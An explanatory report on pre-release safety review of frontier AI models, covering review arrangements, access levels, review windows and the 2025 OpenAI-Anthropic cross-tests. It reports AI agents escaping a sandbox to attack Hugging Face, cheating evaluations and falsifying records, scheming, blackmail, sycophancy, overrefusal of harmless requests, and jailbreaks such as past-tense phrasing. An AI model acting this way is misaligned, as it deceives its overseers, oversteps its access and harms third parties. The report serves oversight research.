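# Voluntary pre-release review among frontier AI developers: how it works, how much it covers, and the case for government involvement

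## What joint pre-release review means and which arrangements exist

In pre-release review, someone other than the developer examines an artificial intelligence (AI) model before customers or the public can use it. The review is joint when several developers agree on the rules, whether they run the tests themselves or leave them to someone else. Since 2023, the leading American developers have entered a handful of arrangements of this general kind, all voluntary, and have discussed several more.

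The subject became pressing in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a sandbox (an isolated test environment with no direct internet access) and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. In an interview published the same week but recorded before the disclosure, Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns the AI developer xAI, proposed that the leading developers review each other's models before release. He wanted reviewers to have a week or two of early access, and the government to step in only if a company ignored a problem that others had flagged. Quiroz-Gutierrez noted in *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs* that members of the industry's existing safety forum did not share unreleased models with one another. As of early December 2026, there is no known scheme in which rival developers clear each other's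 unreleased models.

### Models, releases and tests

In this field, a model is a large neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called parameters or weights, which the developer sets by training on data. A frontier model is one at or near the highest general capability at its date. As the technology improves, the same model can be at the frontier in spring and well behind it a year later. The boundary is also vague, and 李 (2026), in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, points out that this has commercial consequences, because whoever sets the boundary also decides which companies have to submit to assessment.

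A model is released when people outside the developer can use it, and release is often spread over weeks. A developer runs a new model internally, may then give it to selected customers, and later opens it to everyone through an app or an API (application programming interface), which lets other people's software send requests to the model and receive its answers. Anthropic at first declined to release its Mythos model to the public because it was so good at finding security holes. OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 Sol to the US government before its launch and called this a "short-term step" towards wider availability. Strictly, a pre-release review has to come before the first outside customer gets access, and a later check, just before general sale, is weaker. The Hugging Face break-in happened during an internal OpenAI evaluation, so even a strict pre-release review would have come too late to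 prevent it if it had been timed to the launch date.

An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. If a tester finds a fault after launch, a developer that serves a model from its own computers can withdraw it or tighten its safeguards. Nobody can recall downloaded weights, and a user with modest skills can train the safeguards out of them. Pre-release review of an open-weight model is therefore the last chance to find a fault while the developer can still withhold the model.

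An evaluation is a test with a rule for scoring the result. In the simplest kind, testers give the model prompts that include requests for dangerous instructions or abusive material, and record whether it refuses, offers a safe alternative or produces something that would help a person do harm (Kumari, *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*). Other evaluations measure capability, such as whether a model can find an exploitable flaw in software. Google reports the two kinds separately for its Gemini models. Evaluations can also test systems other than the model. In October 2026, OpenAI described tests of its monitoring software for AI agents, which used recorded and simulated incidents where agents tried to evade the monitors or switch them off.

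Red-teaming is less scripted. People try to get past a model's safeguards by misleading it, drawing it into role-play or repeatedly rephrasing a request. Neither a good evaluation score nor a red-team exercise that fails to get past the safeguards proves that a model is safe, and developers do not generally claim that it does. The score covers only the questions in the evaluation, and the exercise shows only that those testers did not succeed in the time they had.

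Anthropic wrote in a paper published on 13 November 2026 that single-prompt tests, and the refusal rates they yield, may reveal little about real use, because a model can answer the first question properly and then give way as the user gradually shifts the context. Time is part of the problem for pre-release review. Long conversations and multi-step tasks take longer to run and read than a list of prompts, so a reviewer with one week will get through fewer of them.

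### Four possible reviewers

The developer can see everything, from the training data to the logs of internal use, but it also has a financial interest in when the model launches. Kumari reports that much of the testing still happens inside the companies, under frameworks that each wrote for itself.

A rival employs people who build the same kind of system and know where such systems tend to break, but in the arrangements tried or drafted so far it sees roughly what a customer sees. Musk's argument for review by rivals is mainly about competence. He doubts that an official without deep technical understanding could tell whether a model should be released, and he thinks that "competitors can keep each other honest". He has a point about competence, but his argument is weaker on motive. Rivalry gives a competitor a reason to look hard for faults, but also to exaggerate them, because it gains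 if the other company's launch is delayed, or to study the unreleased product for ideas. It might instead go easy on a company that will soon be examining its own model.

An outside evaluator hired by a developer sees only what its contract allows, and it depends on that developer for access and often for future work. Both limits apply to METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that Anthropic has given close to the access an employee has. Customer data and model architecture remain off limits, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, and critics object that Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators. Both companies had also sought significant control over what such evaluators may publish, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews, a fight over what gets* (2026). Their fear of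 exposing trade secrets is reasonable, but readers may need the same information to judge the risk.

A government sees what developers choose or are legally required to share. It can compare test results with intelligence that private testers don't have, but politics may influence its judgement. In the United States, the testing office is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. Its director Collin Burns, who had worked at both Anthropic and OpenAI, lost the post after four days. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* cites press reports that White House officials had been uneasy about his ties to Anthropic, with which the administration was in dispute. The episode shows how directly the administration can intervene in the office, but it concerned an appointment and is not evidence that anyone altered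 a test result.

### The promises of 2023

On 21 July 2023, seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made voluntary commitments to the Biden White House. The first was to test their systems internally and externally before release, with independent experts doing part of the work. The commitments covered only models more powerful overall than any then on the market, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. They named no outside tester, set no minimum length for the tests and attached no consequence to a bad result. A company could meet them by having a few specialists test a model briefly and then releasing it as planned.

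The seven also committed to creating or joining a forum for shared safety standards. Five days later, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the Frontier Model Forum, an industry nonprofit. Amazon and Meta have since joined, but xAI has not. The forum is the industry's closest equivalent to a standing joint body, and its members use it to exchange information about vulnerabilities and threats. By April 2026 they were also using it to detect attempts by Chinese competitors to copy American models by harvesting their outputs, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026). The rivals thus cooperate on security where they share an adversary. Examining each other's products before launch would be more demanding, since each company would have to expose its unreleased work to the others.

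In November 2023 the British government held the first international AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park. At its close Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced that governments and leading developers, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft, had agreed to work together on testing new models before and after release. The parties did not publish the exact terms, so outsiders cannot tell whether a company kept its promise if it gave officials two days with a nearly finished model, or access only after launch. The more lasting result was that Britain and the United States each set up a government institute to do the testing. The Trump administration later renamed the American one CAISI.

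### Rivals testing rivals

OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's publicly available models in the summer of 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Rivals OpenAI, Anthropic Team Up for Research on AI Model Safety* (2025). This was cross-testing, in which one developer tests a rival's model, and it took place after release.

Early in 2026, the two companies and their lawyers worked on a legally binding successor. Under the draft, each company would have had API access to the other's commercial models to look for vulnerabilities and hidden dangers, and would have promised not to keep the other's data. The draft excluded unreleased models, according to 华尔街见闻's *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*.

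It is unclear what became of the draft. The other outlets were retelling a story from The Information, *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI*. SBS's *오픈AI-앤트로픽, '서로 AI 모델 검증' 협약 추진* reports that a person familiar with the talks did not know whether the companies had concluded the agreement before the July break-in, and that both companies declined to comment. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow*, treated the negotiations as still under way in late September. The word "neared" in the original headline fits the SBS version better, so it is more likely that the serious bargaining took place in the first half of the year and that its outcome is not public. Even if the companies had signed an agreement on those terms, rivals would not have examined any model until it was on sale.

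Musk's plan goes further than anything the two companies drafted. At a conference in Los Angeles in mid-September, he proposed that xAI, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and "three or four" of the main Chinese companies each let competitors test their new models before launch. The competitors would run a test harness, which is software that feeds tests to a model and records what it does. He objected that developers currently grade their own work. La Tercera's *Elon Musk propone que las grandes empresas de IA prueben los modelos* reports that he conceded review by competitors might be imperfect and said the rival laboratories had not accepted the idea.

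### Arrangements as of December 2026

The outsiders who get to see unreleased models are government testers or evaluators chosen by the developer. According to Tom's Hardware, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed in May 2026 to give CAISI early access to their models, and CAISI had by then completed more than 40 assessments, some on unreleased systems. OpenAI and Anthropic had been evaluation partners of the office since 2024, and all five developers take part voluntarily. OpenAI has also signed agreements with four evaluation groups, one of which, Apollo Research, will work on selected models, including some not yet public, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

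A private standards body is still being planned. OpenAI confirmed in September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on one similar to the body that oversees American brokers, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The founders hoped to launch it, provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA), by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026). They had not decided whether it would test models itself, as ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) also reported. No established outlet had confirmed a launch by 4 December.

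The White House Accord, which six companies signed in late September 2026, covers standing controls and audits inside each company but has no procedure for clearing a particular model. Its commitments are soft. Under the schedule that the administration and the signatories set on 3 December, the companies "will aim to" have a board committee review their compliance by the end of January, as quoted in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Dario Amodei, who is a signatory as Anthropic's chief executive, has since written that only law, not voluntary measures, can secure compliance across the industry, according to El Balad's *أوبن إيه آي" و"أنثروبيك" تدعوان إلى وضع ضوابط لتطوير نماذج الذكاء الاصطناعي*.

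In the table, "binding" refers to a legal duty. A contract may require a developer to give an evaluator access but still leave the release decision entirely to the developer.

| Arrangement | Parties | Applies before release? | Binding? | Status in early December 2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-testing: 2025 exercise | OpenAI, Anthropic | No; publicly available models | No; voluntary exercise | Finished | Bloomberg Law |
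| Cross-testing: draft pact | OpenAI, Anthropic | No; commercial models only | Yes, if signed | Negotiated; outcome not public | SBS; 华尔街见闻 |
| Cross-testing: Musk's peer review | xAI, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and some Chinese developers, on Musk's list | Yes | No agreement exists | Proposed; rivals had not accepted in September | La Tercera |
| SAFA | Google, OpenAI, Anthropic | Yes, through support for outside testing | No rules in force; membership terms undecided | Proposed; founders planning a launch | 李; ETV Bharat |
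| Embedded and other outside evaluators | Anthropic with METR, SecureBio and Faculty; OpenAI with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire | In part; some access to unreleased models, no reported check on every release | Agreements set access and publication terms; no reported power to block a release | METR operating inside Anthropic; OpenAI's first phase agreed | NDTV; ITPro |
| CAISI agreements | CAISI with Google, Microsoft, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic | Yes | No; voluntary | Operating | Tom's Hardware |
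| White House Accord | US administration with SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic | Not tied to single releases | No; voluntary | Signed; first deadlines 31 December 2026 and 31 January 2027 | CNA; El Balad |

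## How a review runs from notice to release

No joint review is in operation, so this section pieces the procedure together from what individual developers and their outside testers do now. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol is a well-documented recent example. At least three outside groups tested it around its launch in the summer of 2026, and within days of its general release, OpenAI agents, some running the same model, broke into Hugging Face. The table lists the steps, and its last column gives failures that have occurred in existing reviews or that their design makes more likely.

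| Step | Input | Output | Usual failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Signs of dangerous capability, or a planned release date | A decision to open a review | The developer plans no release, so nobody opens one |
| Notice | Description of the model, launch date, expected risks | Agreed scope; staff and computing time set aside | Notice comes too late for reviewers to build new tests |
| Access | Accounts, documents, a version of the model | A working connection to a known version | Customers later get a different version |
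| Tests | The model and the reviewers' tasks | Scores, transcripts, examples of faults | The model cheats or recognises the test |
| Draft findings | Scores and transcripts | A report that states how confident the reviewers are | Reviewers lack the time or information to conclude anything |
| Fixes | The findings | A retrained model or tighter safeguards | The symptom goes away and the cause stays |
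| Retest | The changed version; old tests and new ones | Evidence on whether the fix worked | No days remain before launch |
| Release | Retest results; the developer's own risk assessment | Full launch, limited launch or delay | The launch date outweighs the findings |
| Later versions | Notice of changes to the model, its tools or its safeguards | Old findings carried over, or a new review | Nobody has defined how big a change needs a new review |

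### From trigger to launch

Most leading developers already have their own triggers. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares twelve published company policies, nine of which set capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which a model would pose a severe risk without new safeguards. OpenAI has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, and the company must then have safeguards in place before deploying it. A model reaches Critical if it creates a new route to severe harm, and the company must then have safeguards in place during development, regardless of its release plans.

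Each company sets its own thresholds, so a model might trigger a review at one company when an equally capable model at another would not. A company also has to test a model before it knows whether the model meets the threshold. A planned release date would be a simpler trigger for a joint scheme, although it would leave out models that developers don't plan to release.

Reviewers can build tests for a particular model if they have enough notice, but with only a few days they rerun the tests they have. Apollo Research received a first version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026, twelve days before launch, and gave no formal assessment because it expected the necessary experiments to take too long to develop. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a compilation of review periods by miclchen, includes this case. It draws mainly on system cards, the documents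 in which developers describe a model's tests and risks. An AI model did the research and miclchen spot-checked the results, so individual figures may be wrong.

METR (2026) had API access to the final version of GPT-5.6 Sol and to a "railfree" version. METR could also read the raw chain of thought, the text a model produces while it works towards an answer, and OpenAI answered a questionnaire about risks. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* covers biological misuse. SecureBio had access to several checkpoints, which are versions saved during development, and reported results for the one it understood to be the launch candidate. If a developer changes the model after that, the findings describe a version that customers never use.

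The developer checks the draft for confidential material. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's report, and METR says it changed no conclusions as a result.

Some findings are easy to act on. If a model answers too many dangerous questions, the developer can tighten its filters. Reviewers can then rerun the dangerous questions, along with the harmless ones to see whether the filters now block too much. Cheating is harder to fix, because penalising a model for writing about cheating in its chain of thought may teach it to cheat without writing about it. METR credited OpenAI for refraining from this kind of training. A retest after a fix for cheating needs new tasks, because the model may have learned only to pass the old ones.

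The developer then decides on the release. OpenAI treated GPT-5.6 Sol as High in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk, according to its system card, and launched it with corresponding safeguards.

### What each level of access can reveal

A reviewer using the public interface sends prompts and reads replies as a customer would. This is enough to count refusals and find jailbreaks (prompts that get past the safeguards), but it is a poor way to measure dangerous capability. A refusal hides whether the model could have done the task, and limits on the number of requests may leave the reviewer with too few samples for a reliable rate, as *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) points out.

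The developer can relax the safeguards for the reviewer by switching off its classifiers, the separate programs that screen prompts and replies, or by supplying a "helpful-only" model that has not been trained to refuse. The reviewer can then estimate the most the model could do for someone who had defeated the safeguards. Raw chain of thought can help the reviewer tell whether a model failed at a task or declined to try. But the reviewer still works from outputs alone. No sample of prompts covers everything users might type, and Charnock and colleagues report that methods that rely on outputs have been unreliable for finding backdoors, hidden behaviours that a particular input sets off.

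A reviewer with a series of checkpoints can see when an ability or a bad habit appeared. A reviewer who is also allowed to fine-tune a checkpoint (train it further on chosen data) can bring out abilities that ordinary prompts miss. This is especially useful for an open-weight model, because its users can fine-tune it too. With deeper access, the reviewer can inspect the values the model computes internally as it produces an answer, and sometimes find behaviour that prompting had not brought out.

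Training data and logs are the best evidence of why a model behaves as it does. The Decoder reports that after the Hugging Face intrusion, METR listed what an independent investigator would need, including the models, complete transcripts, interviews with staff and a way to search the training data for similar incidents. To be more thorough, investigators would remove parts of the training data and see whether the behaviour changed.

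Deeper access exposes more trade secrets. Even log-probabilities, the numbers a model assigns to each possible next word, can let an outsider work out parts of the model's design. Charnock and colleagues also warn that evaluators who serve several companies could unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. This risk is greater in a joint review, where the evaluator may work for a rival. Charnock and colleagues suggest remedies that come mostly from other industries: reading rooms on the developer's premises, accounts that expire, and interfaces that keep the parameters on the developer's servers.

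They propose three standard levels of access. The lowest gives reviewers the model's outputs and minimal information, and might suit a minor update. The middle level adds partial access to the model's internals, for a significant jump in capability. The highest gives full access, which they recommend for several cases, including when the release decision depends on the review's result. The levels are based on existing literature and expert discussions, and nobody has yet counted how many more faults reviewers find at each higher level. On this scale, METR had only the lowest level of access to the model itself in the GPT-5.6 Sol review, even though it could see the raw chain of thought.

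### Capability, safeguard and alignment tests

A dangerous-capability test measures the most a model can do, so testers remove its safeguards and give it plenty of time. In ExploitGym, the benchmark in the Hugging Face case, an agent (a model that uses software tools over many steps) receives a known flaw in a program and must turn it into a working attack.

METR's usual measure, the time horizon, is broader. It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, at which a model succeeds half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol's result depended heavily on how METR counted cheating, such as extracting the expected answer from hidden source code. METR detected more cheating by this model than by any public model it had tested on the same setup. When METR counted those attempts as failures, the horizon was 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. When it discarded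 them, the horizon was 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. When it counted them as successes, the horizon exceeded 270 hours. METR regarded none of these as a robust measurement. It still concluded, from the general trend and from benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied, that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art.

Safeguard tests measure whether a model's protections work. On SecureBio's BioTIER test, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 66% of high-risk biology prompts, while the best models refuse over 90%. It also answered 99% of the safe prompts properly, which matters because a model that refused everything would score perfectly on the high-risk prompts. The best scores come from models with safeguards both in the model and around it, so a result applies only to the protections that were switched on during the test.

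Alignment testers look at what a model tends to do when it has a choice, such as whether it breaks rules or deceives the people supervising it. METR focused on capability in its GPT-5.6 Sol review, but it also reported that the model cheated and concealed misbehaviour. The incidents OpenAI shared with METR included attempts by the model to get another instance of itself to hide the evidence.

These tests produce more text than people can read, so testers often have another model mark it. Kumari reports Anthropic's warning that such judges can overlook harmful information, favour long answers and prefer models from their own company. In a joint review, one member's judge might therefore score that member's models too high and everyone else's too low. When Anthropic tested how well a model judges proposals for safety research, the model agreed with experienced researchers in 60% of cases. Marking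 test answers is a different task, but the figure is a reason to keep people checking the results.

### When a model recognises the test

A model that recognises a test may behave well for that reason, in which case reviewers can't rely on its score to predict how it will behave when it isn't being tested. According to Forkast, Apollo Research found that GPT-5.6 Sol stated that it was in an alignment test in 16% of samples, compared with 43% for a checkpoint of GPT-5.5.

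As a simple model, suppose that an AI system always behaves well when it recognises a test and misbehaves at a rate p when it does not. If it recognises a share a of the tests, testers will measure a rate of p × (1 − a), so they must divide by 1 − a to recover p. The true rate is about 1.2 times the measured one if the system recognises 16% of the tests, and about 1.75 times if it recognises 43%. Reviewers could work with corrections of that size, but these percentages count only the samples in which the model mentioned its suspicion. The drop from 43% to 16% could mean that the newer model notices tests less often or that it mentions them less often. If it recognised 90% of the tests without saying so, the true rate would be ten times the measured one.

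METR saw substantial awareness of the test environment in GPT-5.6 Sol and concluded that visible bad behaviour is a fairly good sign, because it suggests that worse behaviour would be visible too. If later models show much less of it, METR could become more worried, because those models may have learned to avoid detection. METR thinks a traditional pre-release test can't settle whether they have, because the evidence is in the developer's internal systems.

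Even the transcripts may be unreliable. In the Hugging Face case, the agents wrongly believed that the scoring program would read the record of their actions, and they looked for ways to falsify it. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that agents had succeeded in doing so, on a small scale, in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. OpenAI's technical report on the incident states that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately receive. The two statements are hard to reconcile unless they refer to different records, and a reviewer working from transcripts would need to know which records to trust.

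### Thirty days out of seven weeks

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines more than 50 benchmarks into one index and records how long each leading model stays in the lead. From February 2024 to June 2026, the index had 17 leaders, and the median lead lasted about 49 days. The federal framework's 30-day review window is therefore about 61% of the median lead.

Thirty days is still short for a review. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. That is 28 calendar days, which would leave at most two for draft findings, fixes and a retest. The longest recent window in miclchen's compilation is METR's for GPT-5 in 2025. METR got access on 10 July and gave preliminary results 22 days later, on 1 August. OpenAI released the model on 7 August, which left six days for the remaining steps.

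Most recorded review periods are much shorter. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the government's testing body, had three working days with Claude Opus 4.6, and CAISI had a week. SecureBio had eight days with GPT-5.5. Many developers don't disclose how long reviewers had, so these cases may not be typical.

A 30-day review can delay a release by less than 30 days, because a developer spends part of that time on its own tests and safeguards anyway. Suppose a developer would lead for 49 days before another company's release overtook it, and that company's date stays fixed. If the developer would otherwise launch at once, the review cuts its lead to 19 days. If its own tests and safeguards take three weeks and the review runs alongside them, the review adds nine days, or 18% of the lead. If every competitor waits the same 30 days, the gaps between them do not change, which is a good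 reason for a company to want its rivals in the same scheme.

Epoch's median probably understates how long leads last in any sense customers would notice, because it counts every rise in the index as a change of leader, even one within the margin of error. OpenAI's o1 led for 98 days, and a 30-day review window would have been 31% of that. During a longer window, the developer may also keep changing the model while reviewers test it, which makes their early results out of date.

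### What a check at release misses

The model that carried out most of the Hugging Face intrusion was a research model used by a small number of OpenAI staff. OpenAI did not intend to release it, so a joint review tied to launches would never have started.

The first signs came during training on 8 May 2026, when an agent needed files from the internet for a task but had no internet access, and tried to get out through an internal server that supplied software packages. Within days, agents were leaving notes for one another on that server, and by 26 May some of them had used it to reach the internet. An internal team noticed part of this at the time. OpenAI later found that cheating had increased over the training runs behind the research model, and that training had sometimes rewarded it. In one case, an agent obtained a hidden reference program and copied it into its answer, and the automatic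 reward made such behaviour more likely. A reviewer with access only to the finished model might have noticed the cheating but could not have seen how training produced it.

Internal testing came next. On 26 June, agents in a cyber evaluation took administrator control of the package server. A monitoring tool raised an alarm the following day, and on-call staff advised that the evaluation did not need to stop. The server failed on 4 July. OpenAI took it offline, closed the gaps it had found and resumed cyber evaluations on 7 July. Agents then found another way out, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI linked the attack to its own agents on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face had made it public. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warnings that the company missed or failed to act on.

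METR published its review of GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June, the day the agents took over the server. The review correctly reported the model's cheating. METR was also reassured by OpenAI's extensive monitoring of internal use, which did raise alarms in the following weeks. The weak point was how people responded to those alarms, which an outside tester with an API connection cannot examine.

Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, later spent six days at OpenAI investigating. They found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. OpenAI says the agents were trying to steal solutions to their tasks. METR thinks they were mainly trying to learn how the scoring program worked so that they could fool it. Both attribute the behavior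 to tasks that were probably impossible. No model has solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another were among those 198. The investigation's scope excluded the earlier incidents in training, so OpenAI is the only source for the events of May.

GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, without classifiers and with reduced safeguards. According to preliminary results from OpenAI's own experiments after the event, the company's production setup can make a model over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym tasks. If these results hold, a reviewer could have correctly judged the customer version safe enough to release, and the same model could still have joined an attack from inside the company.

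Reviews of internal use don't need a launch to prompt them. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and told it how they used and monitored AI agents. According to its *Progress Report* (2026), METR concluded before the intrusion that agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without people's knowledge. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wants embedded evaluators to assess training processes as well as finished models. Some legislative proposals would place duties on developers before training begins.

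More reviewers also mean more places a model can escape from. In late July, two of OpenAI's outside testers had containment failures of their own, according to OpenAI's account of third-party cyber evaluations. UK AISI detected unusual data transfers and contained the activity within about an hour. At Irregular, a security testing company, a misconfigured environment gave models internet access after they had been told they had none. A joint scheme that sent each unreleased model to four or five rivals would have to secure a test environment at each one.

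Even if the model stays the same after launch, developers revise the system prompt (the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's first message), connect new tools and adjust filters. Charnock and colleagues note that the software around an unchanged model can significantly affect its performance, and OpenAI's hundredfold difference came from changing only the software and the system prompt. Findings about GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's coding product, would therefore not carry over to a business that runs the model through the API with its own tools and a two-line prompt.

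## What OpenAI and Anthropic found when they tested each other's models

In June and early July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own internal safety tests on the other's public models, and both published their results on 27 August. OpenAI called this the first major exercise of its kind. The testers used the API, so the results apply to the models themselves rather than to ChatGPT or the Claude app, which add further instructions and filters.

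OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's tests of four OpenAI models. Two, o3 and o4-mini, were reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were general-purpose models without that step. Each company also ran its tests on its own models for comparison.

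Both companies relaxed some of the filters that would otherwise have blocked the test prompts. OpenAI had slightly more access. Its report quotes Opus 4's reasoning at length, while Anthropic could not use any test that depended on reading a model's private reasoning. The companies exchanged results before publication to reduce the risk of serious misunderstandings, which also gave each a chance to object to the other's criticisms.

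### OpenAI's tests of Claude

The two companies' models differed most clearly in how they handled factual questions they could not answer reliably. OpenAI used one test about real people and another of short questions with a single correct answer, both without web access. The Claude models declined to answer as many as 70% of the questions. The two OpenAI reasoning models declined far fewer but hallucinated more, meaning they stated more falsehoods as fact. On the questions about people, OpenAI's o3 gave more than twice as many fully correct answers as the Claude models.

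On the short questions, the ratio of correct to incorrect answers was roughly the same for o3 and the two Claude models. Models can have the same ratio but refuse at different rates. Suppose two models are right half the time when they answer. One answers all 100 questions and gets 50 right and 50 wrong. The other declines 70 and gets 15 right and 15 wrong. The second model misleads its users less often, but its answers are no more accurate and it is less useful. For example, Opus 4 declined to write a short biography of the nineteenth-century sculptor Sarah Fisher Ames, while o3 wrote one. The test also exaggerates the problem for ordinary users, since all the models did extremely well on such questions when they could search the web.

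The Claude models did well at following their system prompts. OpenAI hid a password in the system prompt and tried to talk the models into revealing it. Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and o3 all got perfect scores. The Claude models were also the best at sticking to the system prompt when a user pushed against it over several messages.

To test resistance to jailbreaks, OpenAI disguised each of 60 forbidden questions in about 20 ways. Claude scored slightly below o3 and o4-mini, but OpenAI's staff read many of the failures and concluded that most of the gap came from mistakes by the automatic grader. In one case, a landlord asked for help hiding discrimination against tenants, and the grader marked Opus 4 as failing even though it replied with a list of lawful selection criteria. Claude did have a weakness for requests phrased in the past tense. Both Claude models resisted many older tricks, but they listed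 effective tactics for promoting racism when the question was about history.

OpenAI also tested for scheming, which here means breaking a rule to reach a goal and then lying about it. It had built 13 simulated work tasks with Apollo Research, including an impossible programming job that the model could falsely claim to have finished. OpenAI ran each task 100 times and averaged the scheming rates across tasks. o3 and Sonnet 4 had the lowest averages, while Opus 4 with its reasoning switched on and o4-mini had higher ones. As OpenAI acknowledged, the average hides how much the rates vary between tasks. A model that schemes in 90% of runs of one task and never in the other twelve averages about 7%, the same as a model that schemes in 7% of runs of every task.

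The transcripts may be more useful than the averages. When o3 planned to lie, it usually wrote that plainly in its reasoning. Opus 4 often avoided words that suggested deception even while deceiving someone, so a monitor reading its reasoning would have more trouble catching it. Some models also wrote that they suspected they were being tested, as GPT-5.6 Sol later did.

### Anthropic's tests of OpenAI's models

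Anthropic relied mainly on an automated auditor. A helpful-only version of Claude Opus 4 played the user, invented a situation and held a long conversation with the model under test. Another copy of Claude then scored the conversation, usually without being told which model was being tested. The misuse scores came from about 1,000 conversations of 32 turns and another 250 of 80 turns. Bowman and colleagues consider the absolute scores meaningless because they depend on a fairly arbitrary set of 250 starting instructions, but they think clear differences between models are real.

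The main concern was misuse of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. When the system prompt encouraged it, they often gave detailed help with plainly harmful requests from simulated users, including requests for methamphetamine and improvised bomb recipes and advice on attacking sporting events. Some requests took several tries or a weak excuse such as research, but in most cases asking directly was enough. In a less extreme case, GPT-4.1, set up as a financial adviser, recommended that a 68-year-old widow worried about volatility put 55% of her money into equities, including leveraged funds and cryptocurrency. This would have raised the firm's fees from about 1% to around 3%. Opus 4 did many of the same things but resisted more, and Sonnet 4 was about as cautious as o3. The filters that OpenAI had relaxed might have stopped some of this in practice.

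Anthropic found sycophancy, meaning excessive agreement with or praise for the user, in every model, though it was least concerned about o3. GPT-4.1 and Opus 4 were the most likely to encourage a simulated user with apparent delusions. They usually urged the user to seek help at first, then began encouraging the delusions after a few turns, so a test that scored only the first reply would have missed the problem. In one conversation, even o3 helped a simulated cancer patient gather evidence against an oncologist the patient suspected of poisoning, and never expressed doubt.

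Other results were mixed:

- In fictional scenarios that gave a model an opportunity for blackmail, o3 took it in 9% of samples and o4-mini in 1%. Anthropic had modified the scenarios for these two models, so the rates are not comparable with those of the others.
- All the models occasionally reported wrongdoing to outsiders without an instruction to do so, and Opus 4 did this slightly more than the rest.
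- In about 4% of the extreme scenarios, o3 scored high for refusing harmless requests, compared with less than 1% for Sonnet 4.
- The Claude models were better at carrying out a harmful side task without a monitor noticing, mostly because they handled Anthropic's test software better.

Anthropic concluded that no model from either company was egregiously misaligned, and that o3 and o4-mini were overall at least as well aligned as its own models. In the detailed results, however, o4-mini did worse on many measures, including misuse, as did GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. When a second automated auditor looked for harmful behaviour without a prepared list of scenarios, o3 did no better than the Claude models.

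### What the rival's tests added

OpenAI wrote that the faults Anthropic found generally matched problems it was already working on, and that the newer findings came from unusual scenarios, such as those about whistleblowing or spiritual conversations. This confirmation has some value because a competitor has no interest in making OpenAI look good. But the exercise is weak evidence that a rival will find serious faults that the developer has missed. Anthropic said that it had learned about limitations in its own models and improved its tests. Both companies reported that their next models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, were better on misuse and sycophancy, but neither credited the other's tests.

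Anthropic publicly reported that a competitor's model was as good as its own or better, which is some evidence against the fear that a rival will exaggerate faults. The companies may still have been lenient, since each knew that the other was about to publish a report on its models.

A more practical difficulty is that each company had developed its tests on its own models. The table lists five cases and the models that the test design probably favoured in each.

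| Test | How the tester built it | Probably favoured | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflicts between system prompt and user | Red-teamers found the prompts by attacking particular models, and OpenAI replayed them on the others | Claude | OpenAI |
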